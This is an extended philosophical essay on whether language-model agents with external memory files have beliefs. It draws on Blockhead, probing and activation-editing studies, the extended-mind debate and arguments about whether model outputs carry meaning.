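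The table comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined a machine that stores every possible one-hour typed conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine could convince the judge that it was human, yet Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Philosophers now call it *Blockhead*. Block used it to defend *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

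Psychologism allows for minds that work differently from ours. Block allows that one intelligent system might store information in English and apply rules of inference to those sentences, while another first translates everything into an artificial language. Storing sentences in English therefore doesn't count against Dana's agent. Blockhead's problem is that its programmers chose every response in advance, so it works nothing out.

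Nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context window of only 1,000, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill the window, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Bradley's argument, since Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need their conditions to be sufficient for belief, and an imaginary counterexample can show that they aren't. But it does matter for real agents, because a model with hundreds of billions of weights has no room for that many separate answers and must produce most of them in some way that takes less storage.

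*Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a multiplication table ending at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. Millière and Buckner likewise conclude that language models aren't literally Blockheads, because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. They take more seriously the sceptical view that models succeed only on cases close enough to memorised examples.

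Others dispute step 3. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that a table could be an optimised version of a program that models a human mind. Automatic rules could transform the program into the table, so we should credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit to the program. McDermott thinks people dismiss the table because they picture the trivial program that searches it and forget how much the table contains. A convincing table would need to record pauses, for example, since a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not its processing.

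These replies weaken the intuition that the table has no beliefs, but they give no reason to think that language agents have any. Knowing what happens inside the model would help with that. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an earlier survey by Millière and Buckner, treats Blockhead as the default hypothesis and concludes that ruling it out requires close study of how models learn and work internally.

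### Reading and editing a model's activations

*Probing* is a way to find out what information a model's activations carry. Researchers train a separate, much simpler network, the probe, to guess some fact from the activations alone. If h is the list of numbers at one layer of the model, the probe is a function f trained so that f(h) matches the fact as often as possible.

In the best-known example, from 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". Goldstein and Levinstein use it as their main case study. The researchers didn't give the model the rules or the board, yet it mostly predicted legal moves. A move can flip the colour of discs already on the board, so a list of moves doesn't directly state which colour is on which square. Probes nonetheless identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or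 empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

This result alone doesn't show that the model represents the board. Its activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough Othello to work out the board from them. The researchers therefore *intervened* on the activations, changing the colour encoded for a square while leaving the list of moves alone, and checked the model's next prediction. The predictions changed to match the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. So the model was using the information the probe had found.

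An Othello game can begin with any of four moves. In another part of the experiment, Li and colleagues excluded all games with one of these openings from the training data, and the model played those games just as well as the others. A lookup table like Blockhead's, built from the training games, would have had no entries for them.

A model can start out rather like a lookup table and stop resembling one as it trains. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a model on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first the model got every training example right but did badly on new ones. Much later in training, it learned a general method that amounts to placing the numbers around a circle, and then it lost the memorised answers.

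The Othello model may still be less orderly than these results suggest. Other researchers argue that it uses thousands of narrow rules, instead of a few general ones, to get from the board to a move. Even if they are right, the model has an internal state that represents the board and affects its predictions, which no lookup table has.

Researchers could in principle run the same kind of experiment on Dana's agent. They could let the model read that her meeting had moved to three and edit its activations towards those for "ten o'clock" without changing the text. If the agent then ordered the taxi for 9:20, its action would depend on a state inside the model as well as on the words from the file.

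### When does an internal state represent something?

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation, and argue that language models meet all of them.

| Condition | What it requires | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Internal states vary reliably with facts about the world | Probes can recover the locations of places and the dates of events from Llama 2's activations |
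| Causal power | These states affect what the system does | Editing the Othello model's activations changes its moves |
| Commonsense reasoning | The states interact much as ordinary psychology would lead us to expect | GPT-4's judgements about what counts as a mop depend on an object's design and use much as people's do |
| Structure | Relations among the states mirror relations among the things represented | After examples of number codes for reds, GPT-3 could predict the codes for blues |
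| Selection | Something like evolution gave the states their function | Training adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces errors |

The third condition matters most for belief, and the evidence for it is the least direct. GPT-4's answers about mops are behavioural evidence, and Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that a model of Othello's rules amounts to a model of how physical things work. Among the failures they report, a model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to answer questions that require "B is A". They add that systems can meet the conditions to different degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner meets some of them a little, but they think language models do so to a much higher degree.

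Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but they leave open whether the models have stable enough dispositions to act. Programming agents provide some of the best evidence that they do, since these agents break a goal into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But the goals come from the user's prompt, and training leaves models with a mixture of tendencies that have no clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein also object that current agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they can't build up a lasting set of beliefs. This objection doesn't apply to agents with a memory store.

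### When is a representation a belief?

Meeting the five conditions isn't enough for belief, because a wish that there were beer in the fridge also represents beer in the fridge. In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four requirements that an internal state of a language model must meet to count as a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026) set out these requirements in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*.

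*Accuracy* requires the states to be mostly true on matters where we would expect the system to have true beliefs. *Coherence* requires them to be consistent with one another. For example, a model that represents Dana's meeting as being at three should also represent "The meeting is not at three" as false. *Uniformity* requires the model to mark things as true in the same way across subjects, such as meetings and chemistry. *Use* requires the states to help produce the model's output.

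Researchers have looked for such a marking by training probes on statements labelled true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". If a probe works, the model may have a "truth direction", a line along which the activations for true statements lie further than those for false ones. An early probe trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, which counts against both coherence and uniformity.

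Later work by Bürger and colleagues offers an explanation, which is that models have two such directions, and one of them depends on whether the statement contains a negation. In simplified form, the activations for a statement are

a = m + τg + τpd,

where m is an average, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is the general truth direction, and d is the one affected by negation. If every training example is affirmative, p is always +1 and the probe learns the direction g + d. For a negated statement, the signal in that direction is

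τ(g − d)·(g + d) = τ(|g|² − |d|²).

This is zero if g and d are equally long, and if d is longer, the probe classifies true statements as false. A probe that isolates g can avoid the problem, and Bürger and colleagues found that this direction carries over to new subjects. Other researchers have made a model treat a true statement as false by editing its activations along a truth direction. Friedman and Duede accept that such results support accuracy and uniformity, but they find no consensus that models have beliefs. The evidence is least clear for the requirement of use.

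### Do these states guide what a model answers?

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether language models act on beliefs. They were investigating one item on a list of possible indicators of consciousness, which requires a system to form beliefs, act on them and update them by monitoring its own states. They say that meeting this requirement would not prove that a model is conscious.

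Researchers gave two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, questions with two competing answers. In one task, the prompt contained a false claim, for example that the capital of France is New York, followed by a question about what the capital is. The model wrote out some reasoning before its final answer.

To see which answer was stronger inside the model, the researchers copied its activations at one point in the reasoning into a separate run of the same model. That run had a neutral prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the copied activations replaced those for "x". If the model went on to write about Paris, the activations counted as encoding Paris. The "dominance" of an answer b over a stretch of reasoning g is the share of these tests in which it appeared:

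BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢₗ, b),

where hᵢₗ is the activation at step i and layer l, |g| is the number of steps, L is the number of layers, and ψ is 1 if the answer appeared and 0 if not. The table gives the median dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one, so a negative number means that the false answer was stronger.

| What the prompt added to the question | Gemma | Llama |
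|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, credited to an encyclopaedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

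The false answer gained more from an encyclopaedia than from Reddit, as it should if beliefs respond to the reliability of their sources. The dominant answer also tended to be the one the model finally gave. To test whether these states affect the choice, the researchers added activations encoding the rejected answer back in at intervals while the model reasoned. This moved the model towards the rejected answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer, where chance would be 50%. But a case counted as a success if the difference between the two answers' scores shifted in favour of the rejected answer, even if the model still gave its original answer. The experiment therefore shows that these states influence the choice, but it doesn't show that they usually determine it.

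To test monitoring, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues labelled questions 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant an answer had been in the model's activations. They showed the model 30 labelled questions without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new ones. Accuracy ranged from 34% to 54%, while guessing would give 33%. Llama did no better than chance on the harder task, which was to work out what a pronoun refers to.

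When the researchers added activations for the false answer while Gemma processed a factual question, Gemma reported high dominance of that answer on 47% of questions, up from 17%. The wording of the questions didn't change, so Gemma's reports must depend partly on its internal state. This is modest evidence of monitoring, but it doesn't show that the model uses the monitoring to correct itself.

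It is less clear that the states in this study are beliefs. The method detects a concept, such as New York, and a concept, unlike a belief, can't be true or false. The activations might encode New York because the model is about to write the words, or because it has just written that the user is wrong about New York. Averaging over all of the reasoning reduces this problem, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave a comparison with the written reasoning for future work.

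The instruction in the last row of the table, to treat the user as authoritative, gives Gemma no evidence about France, yet it moved Gemma further towards the false answer than the encyclopaedia did. Gemma might have come to represent New York as France's capital, or it might only have been preparing to answer as instructed.

### Belief or acceptance?

Philosophers call the second possibility *acceptance*. In Michael Bratman's sense, to accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. Dana may believe that the drive to her meeting takes 25 minutes but accept, for planning purposes, that it takes an hour, because she would lose a contract if she were late.

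Friedman and Duede argue that current probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. Like a belief, something a model merely accepts would affect its output, could concern any subject, and would have to fit reasonably well with whatever else it accepts. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances change with what is at stake. To tell which an agent has, researchers need to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and observe what the agent does.

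A probe for truth may be detecting something that usually goes with it, such as being widely believed by experts. The results also depend on which categories the researcher chooses. In work on models trained on Othello games, probes gave very different results when they classified squares by whether the piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of by its colour. So a researcher can easily find the concepts she was looking for and miss the ones the model uses.

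Friedman and Duede compare this with research on weakly electric fish, which adjust their electrical signals to avoid jamming one another. Scientists had mapped this response using signals that covered the whole fish. After watching fish catch prey, they realised that prey produce narrower signals. Tests with narrower signals revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Friedman and Duede similarly want researchers to start with what models do across different prompts, tools and conversations, and to use that to guide their search inside the models.

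This is a good objection to relying on probes alone, but a representationalist can't replace probes with behavioural evidence, because Blockhead would respond to changes in evidence and stakes exactly as the model does. Varying the context can show whether an agent's behaviour fits belief better than acceptance, and editing activations can show whether an internal state is responsible for that behaviour. None of the studies above does both. For Dana's agent, doing both would mean making the taxi trip more or less important, adding evidence against the stored time, and checking whether the same state in the model guides the booking throughout.

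Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about the inside view because "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". Researchers can read every number in a model whose weights they hold, but they still have to work out what the numbers represent. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a recent tool for this, the *activation oracle*, a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. An activation oracle might report that Dana's model represents the meeting as being at three. Researchers would still need further tests to establish whether the model believes this or only accepts it.

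### What the store holds and what the model adds

Suppose that when the model reads the line about Dana's meeting, its activations represent the meeting as being at three, and this guides the booking. The file may have held the belief all along, with the model only reading it, or it may have prompted the model to form a belief, as Sydney might form one after reading a note on the fridge.

If the file only prompts beliefs when the model reads it, then at midnight on Monday, when the model wasn't running, the agent had no belief about the meeting. But on the warehouse picture, a person's standing beliefs are also inactive until the mind retrieves them, so a stored sentence isn't disqualified as a standing belief just because a model has to read it.

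The file also has an advantage over the model's weights, because the agent can revise it. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong evidence against it. The weights fail this test because they are fixed, but the short-lived activations pass, since a model can change its answer during a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein infer that a model might have occurrent beliefs without standing ones. A line in a file lasts and can change, so an agent that replaces "10:00" with "15:00" when Dana writes has a standing state that responds to evidence.

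The way models treat the text they receive points in the other direction. In Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' experiment, a claim had more influence when the prompt credited it to a better source. If Dana's model treats a retrieved line the same way, as a report that it might reject, the file works more like a diary than like memory. People sometimes doubt their memories, but they don't usually encounter them as statements by someone else. Training can change how a model treats its notes. Sutradhar and Roger trained one to use whatever was in a certain field as common knowledge. The same file could therefore be close to a set of standing beliefs in one agent and a diary in another.

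The file can hold beliefs only if a suitable system reads it. A lookup table would use the sentence about Dana's allergy without representing shellfish or allergies. If Bradley is right about the table, a stored sentence is a standing belief only when the system that reads it can represent what the sentence says and act on that representation. The Othello results and those that followed make it likely that language models can represent what a sentence says. The evidence that they can act on that representation in the way that belief requires is much weaker.

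## Can text in an outside file be part of a mind?

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that a notebook can contain some of its owner's beliefs and that its location makes no difference. The location of Dana's file might otherwise seem to rule out its containing beliefs, even with a capable model to read it, since nobody thinks a diary remembers the appointments written in it.

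### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers first argue that thinking can happen partly outside the head. Their example is the video game Tetris, in which a player has to fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, instead of imagining the turn. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the turning on the screen is part of the player's thinking. They rely on what philosophers now call the *parity principle*, the rule that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking if it happened inside.

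The same reasoning applies to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed the museum was there even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

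Someone could reply that Otto believes only that the museum is at the address written in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers object that this explanation takes "one step too many". We would have to mention the notebook in explaining almost everything Otto does, which would be as pointless as explaining all of Inga's actions by her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so the two men seem to have different beliefs even though they are physically identical from the skin inwards.

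One objection is that Otto has to read his notebook, whereas Inga remembers. Clark and Chalmers answer with the robot in the film *The Terminator*, which recalls facts by displaying them in its field of vision. They argue that recalling facts this way doesn't stop them from being beliefs. This matters for language agents because a retrieved line reaches the model as text in the context window, just as a message from Dana does.

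Not all easily accessible text counts as part of a mind. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case, which the table applies to language agents' stores.

| Condition | How Otto meets it | Does an agent's store meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | He rarely acts without checking the notebook when it is relevant | Mostly. The scaffold or a fixed instruction makes the agent check first, though users can switch some stores off |
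| Easy access | He can look things up without difficulty | Partly. Searching is quick but can miss the right line, as it did with "the finance thing" |
| Automatic endorsement | He accepts what he reads there at once | It depends on the model. Some treat retrieved text as a report that might be wrong, while training can make others use it as common knowledge |
| Past endorsement | He consciously accepted each entry, and it is there for that reason | Doubtful. The designer, the user or the scaffold may have written the line, and nobody knows whether a model consciously accepts anything |

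Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a person must have consciously endorsed something in the past for it to count as a belief, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. They also allow for borderline cases. The more often someone acts without checking a notebook, the less clearly its contents are that person's beliefs.

Engineers have begun to apply these conditions. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) argues that fast access turns an external database into the agent's own memory. A store inside the agent's running program responds in about 100 microseconds, while one across a network takes about 110 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times longer. But such a threshold is hard to find in Clark and Chalmers's original argument. Otto needs several seconds to find a page in his notebook. They also describe Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly linked to the rest of her brain, and say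 that she believes what she can recall as long as it isn't a struggle. Dana's agent would still book the same taxi if its search took a tenth of a second longer.

*The Library Theorem* (2026) describes a model with an indexed set of files as a new cognitive system rather than a model with a tool, but only if the model consults the files. A model that answers from its training and ignores the index is a closed system. By that standard, the latest note was no longer part of the system when a model answered "Beaumarchais" although the note said "Kyd". *The Library Theorem* therefore requires the store to be "authoritative". This may be too strict a requirement for belief, since Otto ought to suspect a writing error if his notebook put the museum on 530th Street.

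### What Otto has without the notebook

Otto already has beliefs and desires apart from his notebook. He wants to see the exhibition, knows what a museum is and understands English, and the notebook adds the museum's address. Whether a language model has any beliefs or desires of its own is disputed, so Dana's agent may have no mind for the file to extend.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa make a similar complaint about the whole theory. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The mistake, which they call the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, is to infer that one thing is part of another because the two are closely connected. A nerve makes a muscle contract, for example, but it isn't part of the muscle. They add that saying a process is cognitive because it is connected to a cognitive agent leaves open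 what makes the agent cognitive. We can ignore that question for Otto because he is a person, but we can't ignore it for a language agent.

*The Library Theorem* applies the parity principle by pointing out that the files do the same job as a larger context window would. But this comparison helps only if a context window is clearly mental, as Inga's memory is. A context window is also text in a computer, so showing that the files do the same job doesn't show that either is part of a mind.

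One way to fill the gap is to show that the model inside the agent already has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model has occurrent beliefs without standing ones. If so, it is in much the same position as Otto, who can think about the address but can't remember it, and the file could supply the standing beliefs.

Alternatively, the agent might have beliefs as a whole even if none of its parts does. Presumably no single region of Inga's brain believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, yet Inga believes it. Clark and Chalmers describe a person and a notebook as one system whose parts jointly govern behaviour, and the same description fits a model, a scaffold and a store. But Clark and Chalmers start with a person who already has a mind, whereas anyone who argues this way about an agent has to show from its use of its notes that there is a believer at all.

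So Otto's case removes the objection that stored text is outside the mind, but it gives little positive reason to count that text as belief. The objection was also weaker for agents than for people. Otto's notebook is outside his body, so it takes an argument to count it as part of his mind. With a language agent, engineers choose the boundary between model and file, and the agent by definition includes both.

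### Lines that somebody else wrote

Dana can open the file and change "15:00" to "16:00". Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open. They say the mere possibility of tampering doesn't matter, because a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain too. An actual edit is a harder case. If constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement are enough for belief, the agent believes the meeting is at four as soon as Dana saves the file, before the model has run. If the agent must also have endorsed the entry in the past, Dana's edit doesn't give it that belief.

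Designers sometimes write an agent's entire past, as the researchers did for John Lin in Smallville. His first memories were in place before the model had generated any text for him. People also get many early beliefs from others, and few remember accepting them, but a child at least hears what adults say and takes it in.

Dropping the condition of past endorsement would have strange consequences. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), the philosopher Robert Rupert points out that anyone with a telephone can easily reach directory assistance, and most people accept whatever number the operator gives them. Without the condition, Otto would therefore have beliefs about the number of every person in the directory. Likewise, an agent with web search that always checked Wikipedia and trusted it would have beliefs about the contents of millions of articles it had never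 opened.

Rupert thinks that keeping the conscious endorsement condition also creates a problem, because conscious endorsement happens inside a person. If an entry needs an inner mind's approval before it counts, it seems more natural to say that the inner mind is using a tool. For language agents, requiring *conscious* endorsement would also make whether they have beliefs depend on whether they are conscious.

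A milder rule would require only that the believer caused the entry to exist. Rupert credits this idea to William Lycan and objects that a person can create an enormous database with a single keystroke. The rule therefore also needs to require that the believer understood the entry. In Smallville, the scaffold saves every observation automatically, which is as mechanical as the keystroke. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model writes the note itself. If its activations represent what the user said, this is much closer to what Otto does. Agents that write their own notes therefore have a better claim to extended beliefs than the Smallville characters at the centre of the philosophical debate.

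### Does a file behave like memory?

Rupert also argues that notebooks are too unlike human memory for psychologists to treat the two as the same kind of thing. In one kind of experiment, people memorise pairs of names, such as John and his wife Sally. The experimenters then say that the couples have divorced and remarried, and ask the participants to learn the new pairs, such as John and Mary. People learn these more slowly than pairs of entirely new names because the old pairs interfere, an effect psychologists call *negative transfer*. Rupert sees no reason to expect this effect in someone who writes each list in a notepad and reads from the latest one.

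People also remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up their own sentence to connect them than if they read one, such as "The cow chased the ball." Someone who looked up the pair in a notebook would get the right answer either way. Rupert concludes that minds rely heavily on notebooks but don't contain them. He calls this the hypothesis of *embedded* cognition, and thinks it explains the same facts while departing less from common sense.

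A defender of extended minds could define memory more broadly, as any system for storing and retrieving information. Rupert accepts that notebooks would then qualify, but he thinks such a loose category would explain very little. According to Adams and Aizawa, Clark answers such objections by saying that, without empirical research, it is unwise to rule out general laws covering both brains and notebooks. Adams and Aizawa reply that he hasn't produced any such laws, and that the existing evidence suggests brains and tools process information differently.

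Rupert's argument works less well for language agents. A person can keep an address in memory or in a notebook, so the notebook looks like a mere aid, but Dana's agent has only one way of keeping the time of the meeting overnight. The agent also doesn't behave like a person reading from a tidy list. Poikarayil and colleagues' smaller model often gave an outdated answer even when its input included the latest statement. A person might make that kind of mistake while learning the name of John's new wife, but not while looking at the right page. The resemblance to negative transfer is loose, though, because the model's trouble comes from reading the statements rather than storing them, and the outdated answers often matched its training.

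Forgetting gives a more exact comparison. Rupert cites the psychologist John Anderson's finding that much human forgetting follows a power function, in which a memory's strength after time t is proportional to t⁻ᵈ for some constant d. If d = 0.5, strength falls by 29% between the first day and the second, but by less than 2% between the thirtieth and the thirty-first, so human memories that have lasted a month tend to survive. By contrast, Smallville's recency score falls exponentially, by about 11% every day, however old the memory is.

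A programmer could make an agent's forgetting match ours by changing one line of code to replace the exponential function with a power function. Rupert makes his best point when he asks why such patterns are unavoidable in human memory but optional in outside storage. An agent whose forgetting matched ours because somebody typed in the formula would resemble us only on the surface. However, this counts against the agent having beliefs only if belief has to work as human memory does, as strict psychofunctionalists think. Rupert is concerned with how human minds actually work, and he grants that extended cognition is possible.

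*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains agents' memory using Donald Norman's account of why lists help people. A list doesn't strengthen a shopper's memory but changes the task from recalling what to buy to reading it. Similarly, a memory store lets the model recognise relevant text instead of recalling it internally. This accurately describes what retrieval does for the *model*. The store is a tool if the model is the thinker, but if the thinker is the whole agent, the store is one of its parts.

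### Borrowed meaning

Adams and Aizawa's more basic objection is that a cognitive process must involve some content that is not derived. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from social convention, as stop signs and white flags do, so on this view reading and writing them isn't enough to make the notebook part of his mind.

Clark replied that derived content can feature in thought. Someone might solve a logic problem by imagining two overlapping circles, where the overlap stands by convention for the things that belong to both groups. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains only how people came to have such images. Nobody would have mental images of cars if nobody had invented cars, but that doesn't make the content of those images conventional. They also point out that a community can agree on what a white flag means because its members can pick out white flags. People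 can't pick out the firing of particular neurons in this way, so they can't agree on a meaning for it.

If convention doesn't give mental states their content, something else must, and one candidate is Fodor's causal theory. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, a person's concept of a zebra refers to zebras because zebras cause it. A painted mule may cause it too, but only because zebras do. Philosophers haven't agreed on a theory of content, and Menary (2010) complains that Adams and Aizawa don't supply one. Without one, he argues, they have no firm basis for ruling out notebooks as parts of a mind.

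When an agent writes notes for its own use, derived content is harder to distinguish from underived content. In the modified BabyAGI that negates its tasks, the entry "Do not write a poem" leads the agent to write one. So an entry can have one content from English and another from how the agent uses it. A programmer chose this reversal, so Adams and Aizawa could say that the second content is derived from the programmer's intentions. It would be harder to say this of a habit that a model picked up in training, such as treating notes marked "provisional" as settled, because nobody chose it.

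Their point about agreement applies more clearly to activations. Researchers can identify patterns of activations, but if they all agreed that a certain pattern meant "ten o'clock", Dana's taxi would still come at the same time. If an agent has any underived content, it is most likely in its activations. Adams and Aizawa don't require every part of a cognitive process to have such content, so they could perhaps accept retrieving and reading a note as a single cognitive process. But that would not cover the file overnight, when the agent isn't reading it and a standing belief would still have to exist.

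### Do the agent's own notes mean anything?

A note could fall short of even derived content. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, nothing that a language model writes has any meaning. They argue as follows:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
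3. So their outputs are meaningless.

To support step 1, they imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that the stuck object is the animal. The object is actually a piece of sports equipment, and everyone who hears her assumes she means that. Her statement still seems false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend the point to all words, because marks on paper could belong to any number of possible languages. The intention can be *implicit*, meaning that Sita need not be able to describe it. Her thought about the animal only has to explain why she said the word.

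For step 2, Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that a model receives "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. They infer that nothing in the model could determine which kind it means. They add that the same type of network can process proteins or the brain activity of a fish, and cannot detect that its data are language.

This part of the argument is weak. A word has the same list of numbers every time only when it enters the network. Once attention has mixed in information from earlier words, "bat" can have very different numbers in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket. The remark about proteins is true of the general design, but training on English produces different weights from training on proteins.

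Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that a photocopy of a book has meaning, because the copier preserves what the author wrote. If they are right, the paragraph that researchers wrote for John Lin is meaningful, and so is any message of Dana's that the scaffold saves word for word. But the model's own reflection that Klaus is dedicated to his research would mean nothing, even though readers naturally treat it as English. They call the meaning that readers see in such text *ersatz meaning*, and compare it to the meaning someone might see in an ant's trail that happened to spell a sentence. On this view, the entries that an agent composed for itself have the weakest claim, although they had the strongest under past endorsement.

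But step 1 may not apply to an agent's notes. Sita's intention gives her words a meaning because her thought is already about an animal. Her thought can't get its content from a further intention to communicate, because that intention would need another behind it, and so on forever. So the requirement for an intention applies to speech and writing but not to thought. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a writer may need beliefs about how her "future self" will interpret her words, so the agent's note needs intentions behind it if it is a message from Monday's run of the model to Tuesday's, but not if it is part of the agent's thinking, as Otto's entries are supposed to be part of his.

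Defenders of stored beliefs can use this reply, but then they can't assume that an entry represents whatever its words mean in English, and they have to explain what else gives it content. Goldstein and Levinstein avoid the problem because they defend the view that beliefs are states inside the model. They point out that someone who speaks no French might recite French sentences, and we could doubt that the person meant anything by them without doubting that the person had beliefs.

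### Names that no human has used

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), attribute more meaning to what models write. They first defend the view that a model could be like a library, which has no beliefs but is full of meaningful text. Suppose a program that picks words at random from human writing happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The word "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet, because it is a copy of a word that did, but the whole sentence means nothing, because only chance put the words together. Modern models are different because they respond to whether their training text makes sense (one trained on gibberish will produce gibberish), so even their new sentences can inherit meaning from human ones.

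Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an imaginary language, English*, whose sentences and patterns match those of English but whose meanings are wildly different. A model trained on English* would end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English. This shows that the weights alone don't determine what the words mean, but many philosophers already accept something similar about people. In the best-known example, which Clark and Chalmers recall, a person has a twin on a planet where the lakes contain a different liquid. The two behave identically, but their thoughts about what they call "water" are about different liquids because their histories differ. Two identical models could likewise produce words with different meanings if one had learned from English and the other from English*.

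New names are harder to explain as inherited from the training data. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe the person's life. It described "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although no one in the training data used it for him. A model could also draw a new picture out of typed characters, then name and describe its parts, which nobody could have referred to before.

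If the model has no intentions, someone else's might give the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities and find a problem with each:

- **The people who rated the model's answers in training.** Models without such training can probably produce new names equally well.
- **The model's makers.** One team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning.
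- **The person who wrote the prompt.** A random process could have produced the same prompt.
- **The reader.** If a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English.

If models have beliefs and intentions, they can introduce names as people do, and the puzzle disappears. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that models do have beliefs and intentions, at least as interpretationists understand such states. They admit that one could instead deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye presumably would.

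An agent with a memory store can keep using a name it invented. Suppose Dana's agent groups her slides, receipts and train booking under the name "Heron" in its notes. The next day it retrieves the line "Print Heron before 14:00" and prints the right documents. Only the agent has used or read the name, so a reader's intentions can't explain why it refers to those documents. But the makers' intentions explain more here than they do for a model alone, because the makers designed the agent to keep notes for its own later use. Ordinary programs also invent names for temporary files and open the right ones later, and nobody thinks those programs have intentions. The agent's successful use of "Heron" is therefore only modest evidence that it has intentions.

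### Contact with the world

If an agent's notes don't get their meaning from its users and makers, the agent must have its own connection to what the notes are about. The *symbol grounding problem* is how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised this problem for language models with a story about a very intelligent octopus. The octopus taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of the people who live there. One of them then invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't understand what a catapult is, because it has never seen anything on the islands.

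Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what the octopus could represent, but they don't think the story shows that language models can't represent things. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing affects the model's activations, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. A symbol can even represent something that didn't cause it. A barometer's reading can represent a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. A capable system might also infer what sort of world would produce the text it receives, as scientists infer things they can't see. Many current models also take in images, so the objection that they receive only text doesn't apply to them.

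These replies show that a model *could* represent cats, but not that a particular note in a file represents its subject, since many things don't represent their causes. Still, Dana's note is well connected with its subject. Someone moved the meeting, Dana told the agent, the model wrote the line, and the agent can check the time against her calendar or learn from her that the taxi came too early. Part of this connection depends on Dana's words, but most people's beliefs about Shakespeare also depend on the words of others.

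## Is the scratchpad where the agent thinks?

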